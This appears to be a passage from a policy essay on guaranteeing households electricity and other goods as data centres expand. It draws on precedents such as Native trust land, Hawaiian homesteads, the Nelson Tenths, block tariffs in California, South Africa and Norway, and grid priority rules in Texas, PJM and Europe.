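Land needs long leases for the same reason it needs mortgages. Congress allowed longer leases on trust land in 1955, and a study summarised in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Long-Term Leasing Act of 1955* found that more land then stayed in individual trust, probably because keeping it had become more worthwhile. People guaranteed electricity could get the same benefit by selling their surplus each month, and they should not need an official's permission to do so. Leases on trust land still generally need federal approval,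 and Choices, a farm economics magazine, reports that the agency responsible lost another 11 percent of its staff in 2025.

### Alaska's shares

Congress mostly avoided trust title in Alaska's land settlement of 1971. It transferred 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations and gave Alaska Natives shares in them. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years, but Congress promised that they could then sell them for a fair price.

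As 1991 approached, many people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress extended the ban in *Public Law 100-241* (1988). Some congressional officials, fearing a veto by President Reagan, kept the bill from the White House for a time, according to Dolan (1988). Under the current law, *43 U.S.C. § 1629c Duration of Alienability Restrictions*, the ban lasts until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Shareholders of the large regional corporations have never done so.

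This was unfair to anyone who had planned to sell in 1991. The law partly makes up for it by letting a shareholder who votes to end the ban and loses require the corporation, in some cases, to buy the shares. But the law also let the people affected by the ban decide whether to keep it, a choice American trust law never gave the owners of allotments.

The amended law also blocks some of the ways tribes lost land after 1887. Shares that pass to people who are neither Natives nor descendants of Natives carry no vote, according to *P.L. 92–203* (1971), the original act as amended. The law also protects undeveloped land from taxes, creditors and bankruptcy, according to *ANCSA at 35* (2007). An energy right would need similar protection, or a family could lose it to a debt collector without agreeing to sell.

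The settlement's main weakness was that it gave shares only to people alive when it became law. Anyone born later had to wait to inherit them. Corporations may now issue shares to younger people, and several have, but this reduces existing shareholders' dividends. If a corporation pays out $1 million a year to 1,000 equal shareholders, admitting 1,000 children cuts each person's dividend from $1,000 to $500. An energy right for every resident has the same problem, because each person's share will shrink unless the reserve grows with the population.

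### Dying on Hawaii's waiting list

In 1921 Congress reserved about 203,000 acres in Hawaii for people with at least half Native Hawaiian ancestry. They can lease a plot for 99 years at $1 a year. Much of the land was remote and had no water supply, and the programme had awarded only about 1,700 homesteads by 1959, when Hawaii became a state and took over the programme's management.

The land is nearly free, but applicants must pay for a house. A 2020 investigation by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser and ProPublica found that this cost had turned a right for the poor into a programme that often served the middle class. Zalei Kamaile applied in 1987 and received more than a dozen offers, but she could not get a mortgage and was still waiting 33 years later. The typical household on the list earned about $55,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 in three new subdivisions.

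At that time 23,000 people were waiting for residential plots. The state had been preparing plots at a rate that would have taken 182 years to serve everyone. It had recorded more than 2,000 deaths among people waiting, probably a severe undercount because it recorded a death only if the family sent in a death certificate. Civil Beat's *Help with housing continues to elude the Hawaiian community* (2025) puts the number of such deaths since statehood in the thousands.

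By December 2025 more than 29,000 people were waiting for leases, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii is reviving a risky play to get Hawaiians into homes* (2025). The state planned to award 7,000 leases by the end of 2026, many for plots it had barely begun to develop. Holders could then leave the lease to a child or other close relative with a quarter Hawaiian ancestry. But a lease on an undeveloped plot is much like a tribe's right to water without a pipeline to deliver it.

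Lack of money is still the main obstacle for poorer applicants. *DHHL homebuyers in limbo with mortgage financing* (Gomes, 2026) reports that demand for the state's 1 percent loans has outgrown the supply. Some older people who have been waiting for land now get money for rent from the state instead (Kauai Now, *Elegible kūpuna can apply to rental subsidy program*, 2026).

A right to compute could fail poor people in the same way if they first had to buy an expensive device or pay for fast internet. A guarantee should include whatever people need in order to use the good, or at least a way to pay for it.

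### The Nelson Tenths

New Zealand's government failed to reserve most of the land it owed to Māori owners around Nelson, on the South Island. The New Zealand Company, which organised British settlement, bought land there around 1840. As part of the price, it promised to reserve a tenth for the Māori owners, who would also keep their villages, gardens and burial grounds. In 1845 a government commissioner approved a grant of 151,000 acres on condition that 15,100 were reserved.

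The government reserved only about 5,100 acres, according to nzbloglex's *Maori Land* (2025). The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Here ā Nuku (Nelson Tenths) Bill* puts the total shortfall at about 11,715 acres, because it also counts villages and other occupied land. Much of the reserved land brought in little, because the state leased it to settlers on leases that the tenants could renew forever, with rents fixed for 21 years at a time. At 5 percent inflation, a fixed rent loses almost two thirds of its value in 21 years.

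Rore Stafford, an elder descended from the original owners, spent four decades trying to enforce the promise. In 2010 he and others sued under the ordinary law of trusts, which can hold a trustee liable for keeping a beneficiary's land. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had owed the owners an enforceable duty to reserve the full 15,100 acres and to leave the occupied land out of the sale.

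In 2024 the High Court found that the government had broken this duty. It ruled that government land within the original area was still held in trust for the owners' descendants. The government had to pay the current market value of land that was no longer available, as well as compensation for the use the owners had lost since 1845.

In August 2025 the court decided to use government bond rates to calculate the return on lost rents. The choice of rate matters because, over 180 years of compound interest, one dollar grows to about $1,160 at 4 percent and to about $6,500 at 5 percent.

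The government had appealed against the 2024 judgment, and further hearings were due in April 2026, according to the history newsletter Unsettling, but the two sides settled on 17 December 2025. The government agreed to return about 7,583 acres (3,068 hectares) and pay NZ$420 million, according to Te Puni Kōkiri's *Historic agreement for Top of the South Island* (2025). The land is about half of what the commissioner had ordered, and about 94 percent of the 8,033 acres that Nelson City Council's *Te Here-ā-Nuku (Nelson Tenths) explainer* lists as affected by the case.

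No private owner lost any land, and the public can still use the coastal walking track in Abel Tasman National Park under a 25-year agreement, according to the Department of Conservation's *Historic agreement for Top of South Island land* (2025). Parliament passed the law to carry out the settlement in August 2026 (Te Ao Māori News, *Nelson Tenths bill passes third reading after 40 year fight*, 2026), by which time generations of people with a right to the land had died.

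### When the guardian gains from shrinking the reserve

Each of these reserves had a guardian with other interests. New Zealand's government wanted land for settlers. Hawaii's state government used trust land for other purposes and later agreed to pay $600 million in compensation. In the US, settlers could vote but most Native Americans could not. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an alliance of settlers, politicians and the federal Indian Office that reduced Native land.

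A guardian can also gain by keeping control for too long. The economist Fred McChesney argued that the Indian Office wanted a bigger budget, and that land in trust gave its staff work. Dippel and colleagues mention this as one possible reason the agency turned against allotment by the 1930s. This motive would also help explain why the government later kept the land in Native hands but did much less to make it useful to its owners. The land's protection also depended on Congress, which ended the trust for more than a hundred tribes in the 1950s.

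A ministry that sells power to data centres would face a similar conflict if it also managed the reserve for households. An independent trustee would be better, especially if households could remove it. New Zealand's High Court replaced the government with 14 named trustees in July 2025. Households would also need accounts they could check themselves, and meter readings are easier to check than a century of oil and grazing leases.

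The trustee should also gain nothing by delivering less than it owes. If it withholds 300 kWh from a household while electricity sells for 70 cents per kWh, it should owe that household at least $210, the full market price, plus interest. New Zealand's courts applied much the same principle to the Nelson land, but only after the government had had use of the land for 180 years. An automatic payment on the next bill would remove the profit from withholding power without any household having to sue.

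## Household blocks of energy at a fixed price

Some governments already guarantee households electricity on protected terms. California charges less for a first block of use, South Africa provides a first block free, and Norway fixes the price of nearly all the electricity a home uses. Elsewhere, the public has first claim to the power from particular dams. Most of these schemes run through ordinary meters and bills, which makes them the closest precedents for guaranteeing a household 300 kWh a month.

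### One bill before and after the price triples

Suppose a household uses 400 kWh a month and the market price is 20 cents per kWh. The government could fix the price of the first 200 kWh at 10 cents, or it could pay the household a cash rebate of $20 a month. At first the two are worth the same. If the market price then triples to 60 cents, the fixed price saves the household $100 a month, while the rebate is still $20.

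| | Monthly bill at 20 cents | Monthly bill at 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $80 | $240 |
| Fixed cash rebate of $20 | $60 | $220 |
| First 200 kWh at 10 cents | $60 | $140 |

The block now saves the household $100 a month, while the rebate still saves it $20. To match the block, the rebate would have to rise to $100. Either way, taxpayers, other customers or the owners of power stations have to pay the extra $80.

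The household's bill still more than doubles, because the fixed price covers only half of its electricity. A neighbour who used only 200 kWh would pay $20 throughout.

### California's baseline allowance

California's legislature passed the Warren-Miller Energy Lifeline Act in its 1975–76 session, and the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, set the first protected quantities in 1976. The current text, reproduced by LegiScan, requires a "baseline quantity" that covers a significant portion of the average customer's reasonable needs. According to PG&E's *Baseline Allowance*, this means 50 to 60 percent of average use in each climate zone, or 60 to 70 percent in winter for homes with electric heating. If the average home in a zone used 600 kWh a month, the baseline there would usually be 300 to 360 kWh. People with certain medical needs can get more.

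The law guarantees a discount, not a fixed price. Other customers pay for the discount through a higher rate on whatever they use above the baseline. Before 2000 the two rates differed by only 15 to 18 percent. After the electricity crisis of 2000–01, the utilities had huge losses to recover, and regulators almost froze the price of the first units and applied the increase to heavy use. By 2006 a customer of Southern California Edison paid 11.6 cents per kWh up to the baseline and 30.5 cents for anything above twice the baseline.

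Borenstein (2010), in *The Redistributional Impact of Non-linear Electricity Pricing*, combined these customers' bills with census data on income to see who gained from the steep tariff. Compared with a single price for everyone, it would have saved households with incomes below $20,000 about $9 to $11 a month without other help. Households with incomes above $100,000 would have paid roughly $16 to $21 more. The actual saving for the poorest group was only about $5, or 12 percent of the bill, because many were already on CARE, a discount for people with low incomes.

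The tariff redistributed so little because electricity use is a poor sign of need. By one of Borenstein's estimates, the poorest group used 15 kWh a day and the richest 26, a much smaller gap than the gap in their incomes. About a third of customers not on CARE used less than the baseline, while 15 percent of those on CARE used more than twice the baseline. A studio flat received the same baseline as a four-bedroom house in the same region, so the tariff could favour a well-paid person living alone over a poor family of six. The regional adjustments also helped richer places, since average use depends on home size and air conditioning as well as weather.

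A tiered tariff creates waste because some people go without electricity that they value at more than it costs to supply, while others use electricity that they value at less. Borenstein also estimated that if a 1 percent rise in price reduced use by 0.1 percent, this waste would have come to $67 million a year, compared with $160 million transferred to the two poorest groups. If people responded three times as strongly, the waste would have exceeded the transfer. CARE moved money to poor households with much less waste.

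These figures assume that an extra kWh cost 16 cents to supply. At 21 cents, with the weaker response, the waste falls to 14 cents per dollar transferred. At 26 cents, the tiered tariff wastes less than a single price based on average cost, because that price would be too low to make people economise. This objection to block tariffs is strongest when electricity is plentiful. If AI made new supply very expensive, a cheap first block followed by a high price might be both fairer and more efficient than a single price.

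California has since moved away from steep tiers. In 2015 the regulator decided to keep only two main tiers, with a price difference of about 25 percent. In 2025 and 2026 the large utilities introduced a fixed charge of about $24 a month, with lower charges for people on low incomes, and reduced the price per kWh in exchange. A small user who doesn't qualify for a lower charge now pays about $24 a month before using any electricity, which offsets part of the benefit of the baseline.

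### South Africa's free 50 kWh

South Africa's policy entitles poor households to 50 kWh of free electricity a month, or slightly more in some municipalities. National Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Division of Revenue* sets aside R21.6 billion for this in 2026/27, enough for 11.2 million households at R161 a month each.

Most eligible households don't receive the free electricity. Dan Marokane, the chief executive of the state power company Eskom, said that 2 million of nearly 10 million do (Nozulela, 2025). A much lower figure in the press, 485,000 of 2.1 million eligible households in late 2025, covers only the areas that Eskom supplies directly (Eskom, 2025).

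Serving 2 million households at R161 a month costs about R3.9 billion a year, which leaves nearly R18 billion. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported that the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, blamed municipalities for spending the money on other things. Cherry (2026), in *Increasing free electricity allowance won't help if municipalities don't deliver*, argues that they use it to pay staff. Nobody can trace most of it because municipalities don't have to account for it separately, according to Burger (2026) in *Nersa approves free basic electricity rate for 2026/27*.

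This can happen without any theft, because the Treasury pays an unconditional grant based on the number of poor households in each municipality, not the number that get free electricity. In areas that Eskom supplies, it bills the municipality R2.38 for each free kWh. Registering one more household therefore costs the municipality R119 a month and brings in no extra money. If the Treasury paid only for units that reached a meter, registering households would cost the municipality nothing.

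Households usually have to apply to join a municipal register of the poor. Stats SA's *Alleviating poverty* explains that each municipality sets its own criteria, largely according to what it can afford. *Restructuring Free Basic Services to Support Equitable Development* (2025), a brief from the Johannesburg research institute PARI, says many municipalities restrict registered households so severely that some may be worse off for joining. Ramokgopa now wants a national database linked to the population register and the welfare system, with Eskom supporting households directly.

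The free block has kept its value as prices rose, but it has fallen further short of what households need. South African electricity tariffs have gone up by about 977 percent since 2007, Ramokgopa said in August 2026, according to allAfrica. A fixed cash payment that bought 50 kWh in 2007 would buy less than 5 kWh today. Even in 2007, 50 kWh was a small amount, and poor households now often own a fridge, a television and a kettle. PARI thinks a household needs 350 kWh a month to cook every day, heat water and perhaps run a small business.

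eNCA's *Free Basic Electricity could increase* (2026) reports that Ramokgopa has proposed raising the block to between 200 and 300 kWh. At R2.38 per kWh, giving this to all 11.2 million households would cost R64 billion to R96 billion a year. Giving 200 kWh to only the poorest 7.5 million, the group PARI would concentrate on, would cost about R43 billion. The government's new electricity pricing policy doesn't include the proposal, so it is unclear who would pay, according to Polity's *South Africa has new electricity pricing rules after 18 years* (2026). If all of the present budget reached households as free electricity, it could provide 200 kWh to about 3.8 million of them, nearly twice as many as now receive 50 kWh.

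### Norway's fixed price

Since October 2025, Norwegian households have been able to choose a state-backed price called Norgespris, or "Norway price". It is 40 øre per kWh before tax, or about 4 US cents, with grid charges on top. The state pays the difference when the market price is higher, and the household pays the state when it is lower, according to the IEA's *Electricity support scheme*. The price covers up to 5,000 kWh a month for a home and 1,000 for a holiday cabin, according to *Dette er Norgespris* from NVE, the Norwegian energy regulator. Anyone who joins must stay until the end of 2026. The price will rise to 45 øre in 2027, according to ABC Nyheter's *Norgespris øker til 45 øre per kilowattime i 2027* (2026), and the scheme is due to end in 2029.

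For households that don't choose the fixed price, the state covers 90 percent of the part of the market price above 77 øre per kWh, according to the IEA's *Lower cost of consumer electricity bills*. If a home uses 2,000 kWh in a month when the market price is 120 øre throughout, the electricity costs 2,400 kroner before tax and grid charges with no help, about 1,630 under this older scheme and 800 at the fixed price.

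Such protection is expensive when prices rise. The Norwegian government budgeted 11.5 billion kroner for all its electricity support in 2026, then had to add 10 billion. It has proposed 16.4 billion for 2027 (Sævold 2026, *16,4 milliarder kroner til Norgespris og strømstøtte*). But high prices also raise the state's income, because it owns much of the hydropower and taxes the profits of the rest.

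A fixed price without a tight limit saves the largest users the most money. In the earlier example, protecting every unit at 10 cents would save a 400 kWh household $200 a month and a 2,000 kWh household $1,000. Norway's limit does little to prevent this, because it allows 60,000 kWh a year and the government classes anything above 16,000 as high consumption. According to the Norwegian government's *Norway Price for electricity* (2026), 82 percent of high-use households in southern Norway had joined by May 2026, compared with 47 percent of low-use ones. High-use households made up 44 percent of the homes in the scheme and used 69 percent of the electricity it covered.

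Many of these homes are large, and others are cold and have electric heating. A lower limit would hurt households in both groups. The case for covering holiday cabins is much weaker, since people who own a second home are rarely poor.

### Does a fixed price make people use more?

A household that always pays 40 øre has little reason to save when electricity is scarce. Complainants have asked the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces state aid rules in Norway, to act against the scheme. They argue that in January and February 2026, homes in eastern Norway with the fixed price increased their consumption by about 5 percentage points more than homes without it. They also cite an estimate that the scheme would add about 1 TWh to demand in its first year, a little under 1 percent of Norway's consumption.

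The government replies that the two groups were never comparable. Large homes with electric heating were the most likely to join, and that January and February were the coldest in 16 years. Weather seems to explain most of the overall increase. In southern Norway, household consumption from January to April was 13 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Moja Norwegia's *Cheaper electricity for people, more expensive for the budget*. Consumption in offices, schools, hotels and other services, which can't join the scheme, also rose by 11 to 13 percent in January and February.

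Consumption in holiday cabins rose by 25 percent, which is harder to explain by the weather alone. The fixed price was a much bigger change for cabin owners because cabins had received no support before, while the older scheme already protected most other households from high prices. Comparing the two groups therefore can't show how much electricity people would save if they paid the full market price.

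Studies generally find that Norwegian households respond little to electricity prices in the short run. Norway's grid operator found that people reduced consumption by only 2 to 3 percent in the most expensive hours. A fixed price may affect what people buy for their homes more than how much electricity they use. Norway's Climate Council considers the fixed price one of the main reasons for a steep fall in home solar installations, though that market was already declining when the government announced the scheme.

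### Paying people for what they do not use

A government can protect people from high prices and still reward them for saving. It does this by paying them for the unused part of their block. The household's bill is then

bill = px − (p − f)B

where p is the market price, f the protected price, x the household's consumption and B the size of the block. The second term is a credit that doesn't depend on how much the household uses.

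With a market price of 60 cents, a protected price of 10 cents and a block of 200 kWh, the credit is $100. A household that uses 400 kWh pays $240 − $100 = $140, the same as under the ordinary block tariff. If it cuts its use to 300 kWh, it pays $80. A household that uses only 150 kWh would pay $15 under the ordinary tariff, but with the credit it receives $10. Each kWh saved is worth 60 cents to every household, including those that never use their whole block. This is the same as letting households sell the unused part of their block to the state at the market price, so it has the advantages of Sah's resalable rations.

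Germany used a similar method in 2023, calculating each household's credit from 80 percent of its past or expected consumption, so anyone who used less kept the full saving. But households that had used the most before the crisis received the largest credits. An equal block for each resident would avoid this, though it would give less help to people in badly insulated homes.

Paying for unused electricity also costs more than the ordinary tariff. An empty flat would earn $100 a month, so the credit should go only to people's main homes. Some poor families might turn off the heating to get the money, so a government might want to limit the payment in winter.

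### Power from particular dams

Norway ties the guarantee to a source of electricity. Owners of larger hydropower plants must by law sell up to 10 percent of their power to the municipalities whose rivers they use, at roughly the cost of production. This "concession power" comes to roughly 9 TWh a year. A municipality can claim only as much as its area needs for general supply, and the rest goes to the county.

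Municipalities may resell the power and spend the profit as they like. Suppose one with 5,000 residents buys 50 million kWh a year at 12 øre per kWh and sells it at 60 øre. It earns 24 million kroner a year, or 4,800 per resident. If the selling price doubles to 120 øre, it earns 54 million. This works like a rent dividend for the municipality. Residents usually benefit through schools and care homes, but a family with a high electricity bill has no claim to any of the power. Cities without hydropower get very little.

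Quebec reserved a much larger amount. In 2000 its legislature required the public utility Hydro-Québec to supply up to 165 TWh a year to consumers in Quebec at an average of 2.79 Canadian cents per kWh, before delivery costs. From 2014 this price rose with inflation for most customers, though not for the largest industrial ones. This reserve, known as heritage electricity, is for all consumers in Quebec, including factories. The household tariff also has its own lower-priced block. From April 2025 the first 40 kWh a day cost 6.9 cents per kWh and the rest 10.7 cents. At about 1,200 kWh a month, this block is 24 times the size of South Africa's.

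New users can reduce existing users' share of a low-cost reserve. Suppose consumers use 165 TWh at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and another 20 TWh from new sources at 11 cents, for an average of 3.9 cents. If data centres add 20 TWh more at 11 cents, the average rises to 4.6 cents, and everyone pays 18 percent more for generation. The 165 TWh still costs 3 cents, but existing consumers now share it with the data centres. Since 2023, Quebec has required government approval for new connections of 5 megawatts or more.

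In the United States, several federal laws give public bodies and cooperatives priority in buying electricity from federal dams. The government sells this "preference power" at cost. The largest seller is the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest. Since 2011, each local public utility there has been able to buy a set amount at a low rate, recently between 3 and 4 cents per kWh. If its customers need more, the utility must pay Bonneville the cost of new supply or buy elsewhere. New contracts will continue a version of this system from 2028 to 2044.

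A 1980 law also stops large new demand from diluting this supply of cheap power. If a single site's demand grows by an average of 10 megawatts or more within twelve months, the local utility can't buy cheap federal power to supply the increase. Ten megawatts is about 88 million kWh a year, which a large data centre can easily use. A company could stay below the threshold by growing more slowly, so a similar rule for household energy should count a site's total size as well as its yearly growth.

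Preference goes to utilities rather than people. Most residents of Portland, Oregon, who buy from a private company, have no first call on power from nearby federal dams, though the 1980 law gives customers like them some compensation. A right to power from dams also depends on rainfall. When drought lowered Lake Powell, on the Colorado River, the federal agency that sells its power reduced deliveries from late 2021, and local utilities had to buy replacement power at market prices. A household's guaranteed power should therefore come from the whole electricity system, or at least from several kinds of power station.

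### Keeping the block useful as demand grows

South Africa, Quebec and Bonneville all fixed a quantity that covered less of people's needs as demand grew. California avoids this by linking its baseline allowance to average consumption, but this works only if utilities update their allowances. In the early 2000s the CPUC noted that San Diego Gas & Electric had not revised some of its electricity allowances since 1989. PG&E now recalculates its allowances every four years.

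An allowance based on average consumption can also shrink when prices rise, which is when households most need it. If a price rise made the average home cut its use from 600 to 400 kWh a month, a baseline set at 50 percent of average use would fall from 300 kWh to 200. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum that no review may reduce.

Someone also has to pay for each increase. If the market price is 60 cents per kWh and the protected price is 10 cents, every additional 100 kWh costs $50 per household per month. A legislature that enlarges the block should decide in the same law whether taxpayers, power companies or large users will cover this cost.

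## Who is served first when power is short

A guaranteed block protects a family from high prices but not from a blackout. Many countries have rules about who loses power first when there isn't enough for everyone. Such a rule gives people an in-kind right without a fixed quantity. A household with priority keeps its supply until users lower on the list have lost theirs, but it has no claim to a set amount such as 300 kWh. Priority can also determine which new users the grid operator connects first.

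In an emergency, giving homes priority protects them only if there is enough other demand to cut. If homes in a region need 500 megawatts (MW), data centres 200 MW and other businesses 300 MW, cutting all non-household demand can cover a shortfall of up to 500 MW.

| Rule | Homes lose in a 120 MW shortage | Homes lose in a 300 MW shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same percentage cut | 60 MW | 150 MW |
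| Data centres first, then equal cuts | 0 | 62.5 MW |
| Homes last | 0 | 0 |

Grid operators usually have to switch off whole circuits, each of which may serve thousands of customers, rather than individual homes. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities spared circuits that supplied hospitals, so some people who lived near a hospital kept their power while millions of others lost theirs. Utilities also cut off gas wells and processing plants whose owners had not registered them as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel. A rule that put homes ahead of every business could therefore prolong a blackout. Large data centres are easier to cut off, since they usually have their own high-voltage connection and backup generators.

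### Europe's protected gas customers

The European Union gives households priority for gas. Under a 2017 regulation, every household on a gas distribution network is a protected customer. Governments may add small businesses, essential social services such as hospitals, and some district heating plants. But small businesses and social services together can't account for more than 20 percent of a country's gas consumption. Without a limit, governments could protect so many users that few would be left to cut first.

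Gas companies must also be able to supply protected customers in three situations:

- a week of extreme cold that occurs once in 20 years
- 30 days of exceptionally high demand that occurs once in 20 years
- 30 days of an average winter after the largest single pipeline or terminal fails

If a country still can't supply its households, a connected neighbour must help, even if it has to cut off some of its own factories. The receiving country pays compensation.

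When Russia reduced its gas deliveries in 2022, these rules shaped Germany's emergency plans. Households and hospitals would be cut off last, so the network regulator collected data from large industrial users to work out which ones it could shut off with the least damage. In July, Robert Habeck, the economy minister, objected that the EU had designed the rules for short interruptions, not for a shortage lasting months, and said households had to do their part. His objection had some force, because a glass furnace that cools down may never work again, while a family can turn its thermostat down by two degrees. In December 2022 the EU let governments temporarily restrict protected customers' non-essential use.

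Germany's regulator never had to order factories to stop. EU governments had agreed to aim for a voluntary 15 percent cut in gas use, and consumption fell by about 18 percent between August 2022 and March 2023. High prices and mild weather helped. As at Mono Lake, the priority given to households needs a limit, since few people would put heating a family's swimming pool ahead of running a factory.

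### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6 became law in June 2025 and applies to sites that want 75 MW or more, though the state's utility commission may lower the threshold. Any such site that connects after 2025 must have equipment that lets its utility cut it off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts. During an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it. A separate voluntary scheme is meant to pay large users to cut back when given at least a day's notice.

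Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that they control the site, and disclose whether they have applied for a similar project elsewhere in Texas. The duty to accept cuts doesn't apply to data centres that connected earlier, critical gas facilities, or industrial plants where a power cut would endanger life on the premises. Exempting the gas facilities avoids repeating a mistake of 2021, when some of them had their power cut.

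The law lets operators cut power to large sites but doesn't clearly require them to cut every such site before any home. Much depends on the detailed rules, which the commission was still writing in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Abbott to Data Center Titans* (2026).

### Three ways to ration new connections

Grid companies have traditionally connected customers in the order they applied. In the Netherlands, where thousands of businesses are waiting for capacity, the regulator changed this order from October 2024. Projects that relieve congestion, such as well-placed batteries, now come first. Security services and urgent health care come second, and basic needs such as drinking water, schools and housing come third. Data centres get no priority. If 10 MW becomes available, a hospital that applied last month can take what it needs before a data centre that has waited for five years.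 But existing customers keep their capacity, so the hospital must wait until some becomes free.

Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, sets conditions instead. In 2021 its regulator told grid companies to consider whether an applicant's area was short of capacity and whether the site could generate its own power. New connections around Dublin largely stopped. Under a December 2025 policy, large new data centres can connect again if they provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. They must also eventually cover 80 percent of their yearly consumption with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

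British Columbia's government caps the power it offers data centres at 400 MW every two years, with 300 MW for AI projects and 100 MW for others. At full use, 400 MW comes to 3.5 TWh a year. Companies compete for it, partly on price and partly on what they offer the province, in a process that opened in early 2026. Mines, gas export plants and most other industries don't have to compete, so they could take the power that the cap saves. Like Noah Smith's proposed limit, the cap doesn't guarantee any of that power to households.

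### The PJM dispute

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for about 67 million people, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. It holds auctions in which power companies promise to have capacity available in a future year. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts (GW) short of what PJM needed for reliability, according to a June order by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026).

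PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could refuse new loads it couldn't serve reliably, and FERC denied the complaint in March. FERC reasoned that PJM must identify a capacity shortage but does not have to solve it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. The Navajo Nation faced a similar problem because it had a right to water that nobody had a duty to deliver.

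In August PJM proposed a ranking instead. New sites of 50 MW or more could connect without bringing enough new power supply to cover their demand, but they would lose power first in an emergency, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). A 300 MW data centre that brought 200 MW of new supply, for example, would have 100 MW uncovered. PJM would cut that part before it called on customers who are paid to reduce their use in emergencies, as Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains.

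FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that PJM was intruding on the states' authority and might be discriminating between customers, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The industry had made similar objections to an earlier version in 2025. The complaint about discrimination has some merit. Two identical factories without their own supply would have had different rights if one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, because the plan counted only load added after 1 June as new. But any ranking treats some customers worse than others, so legislators need to state clearly which differences between customers justify worse treatment. The decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

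FERC allows customers to choose lower priority. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes new services for data centres built beside power stations. One lets a site start taking power before the grid upgrades it needs are finished, if it accepts interruptions. A company that can pause its work may prefer this to waiting years for a full connection.

FERC has also ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for large users. According to FERC, the orders of 18 June gave the operators 60 days and covered issues such as connection studies, cost shifting and services for flexible users. The orders did not themselves change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The operators filed proposals on 16 November. Howland's *Grid operators file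 closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM wants to study new power stations and new large users together in a one-year review. PJM therefore still has no general rule that cuts power to new data centres before homes.

### The Texas pause and the moratorium bill

Texas went further on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT. None may proceed until the audit is complete. Companies must disclose their expected use of power and water, their own generation, their public subsidies and who controls them. ERCOT had received requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90 percent came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

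The order delayed at most about 300 large projects and did not apply to many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the utility commission to seek wider powers over the industry when the legislature meets in January 2027.

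Abbott's order does not entitle any Texan to electricity, although he declared that "Texans must come first". Once a project passes the audit, it can compete with households for power as before. That may be why industry leaders praised the audit (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). Serious developers could also gain if the state removed speculative rivals from the queue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442), which has not become law. It would halt new AI data centres until comprehensive regulation is in place, according to *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch campaign page that supports the bill. On 17 November, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

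Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, thinks Britain must avoid a similar backlash. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he cites research that AI could raise the country's productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year, and proposes a public fund that would share the profits. A moratorium might protect access to electricity, but it would also make compute scarcer, so companies that already owned data centres could charge more to people who needed AI for work or study. A rule that let data centres connect but cut their power first in an emergency would avoid much of this harm.

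### Ways around the rules

A company can try to stay below a threshold by splitting its site. Three neighbouring buildings of 45 MW each would all avoid a 50 MW rule if they were counted separately. PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) therefore added up all the demand at a site, including connection points within a one-mile radius. This would cover the three buildings, but probably not if they were several miles apart. Counting everything under common ownership would cover those too, though regulators would then have to look for nominees, as the FCC did with spectrum.

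Speculative applications are a bigger problem. A developer that wants one 500 MW site may apply in five places, which adds 2,500 MW to the queue. In Britain, 315 data-centre projects had applied for connections by July 2026, and Byrne thinks some were speculative or duplicates. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites analysts who say it might need only 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large users. Real projects can also shrink or run late, so speculation does not explain all of the difference. If the forecasts had not been lowered, customers could have paid for power stations that nobody needed.

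Requiring developers to commit money up front discourages such applications. In 2025 Ohio's regulator made new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio pay for at least 85 percent of the power they requested, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. The utility's queue then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This kind of rule is harder on small developers than on the largest technology companies, which can easily afford the commitment.

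A data centre that brings its own generation may still compete with other users. A 1 GW gas plant running constantly burns roughly as much gas as 900,000 average American homes. It also needs turbines that a utility might otherwise have bought, and the main manufacturers are booked until around 2030. If the plant breaks down, the data centre may turn to the public grid. FERC found in its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025) that PJM's planning didn't fully account for customers with their own generators, and that these customers shifted costs onto others. A priority rule for electricity therefore needs a matching one for gas, and new generation should count only if it adds to the total supply.

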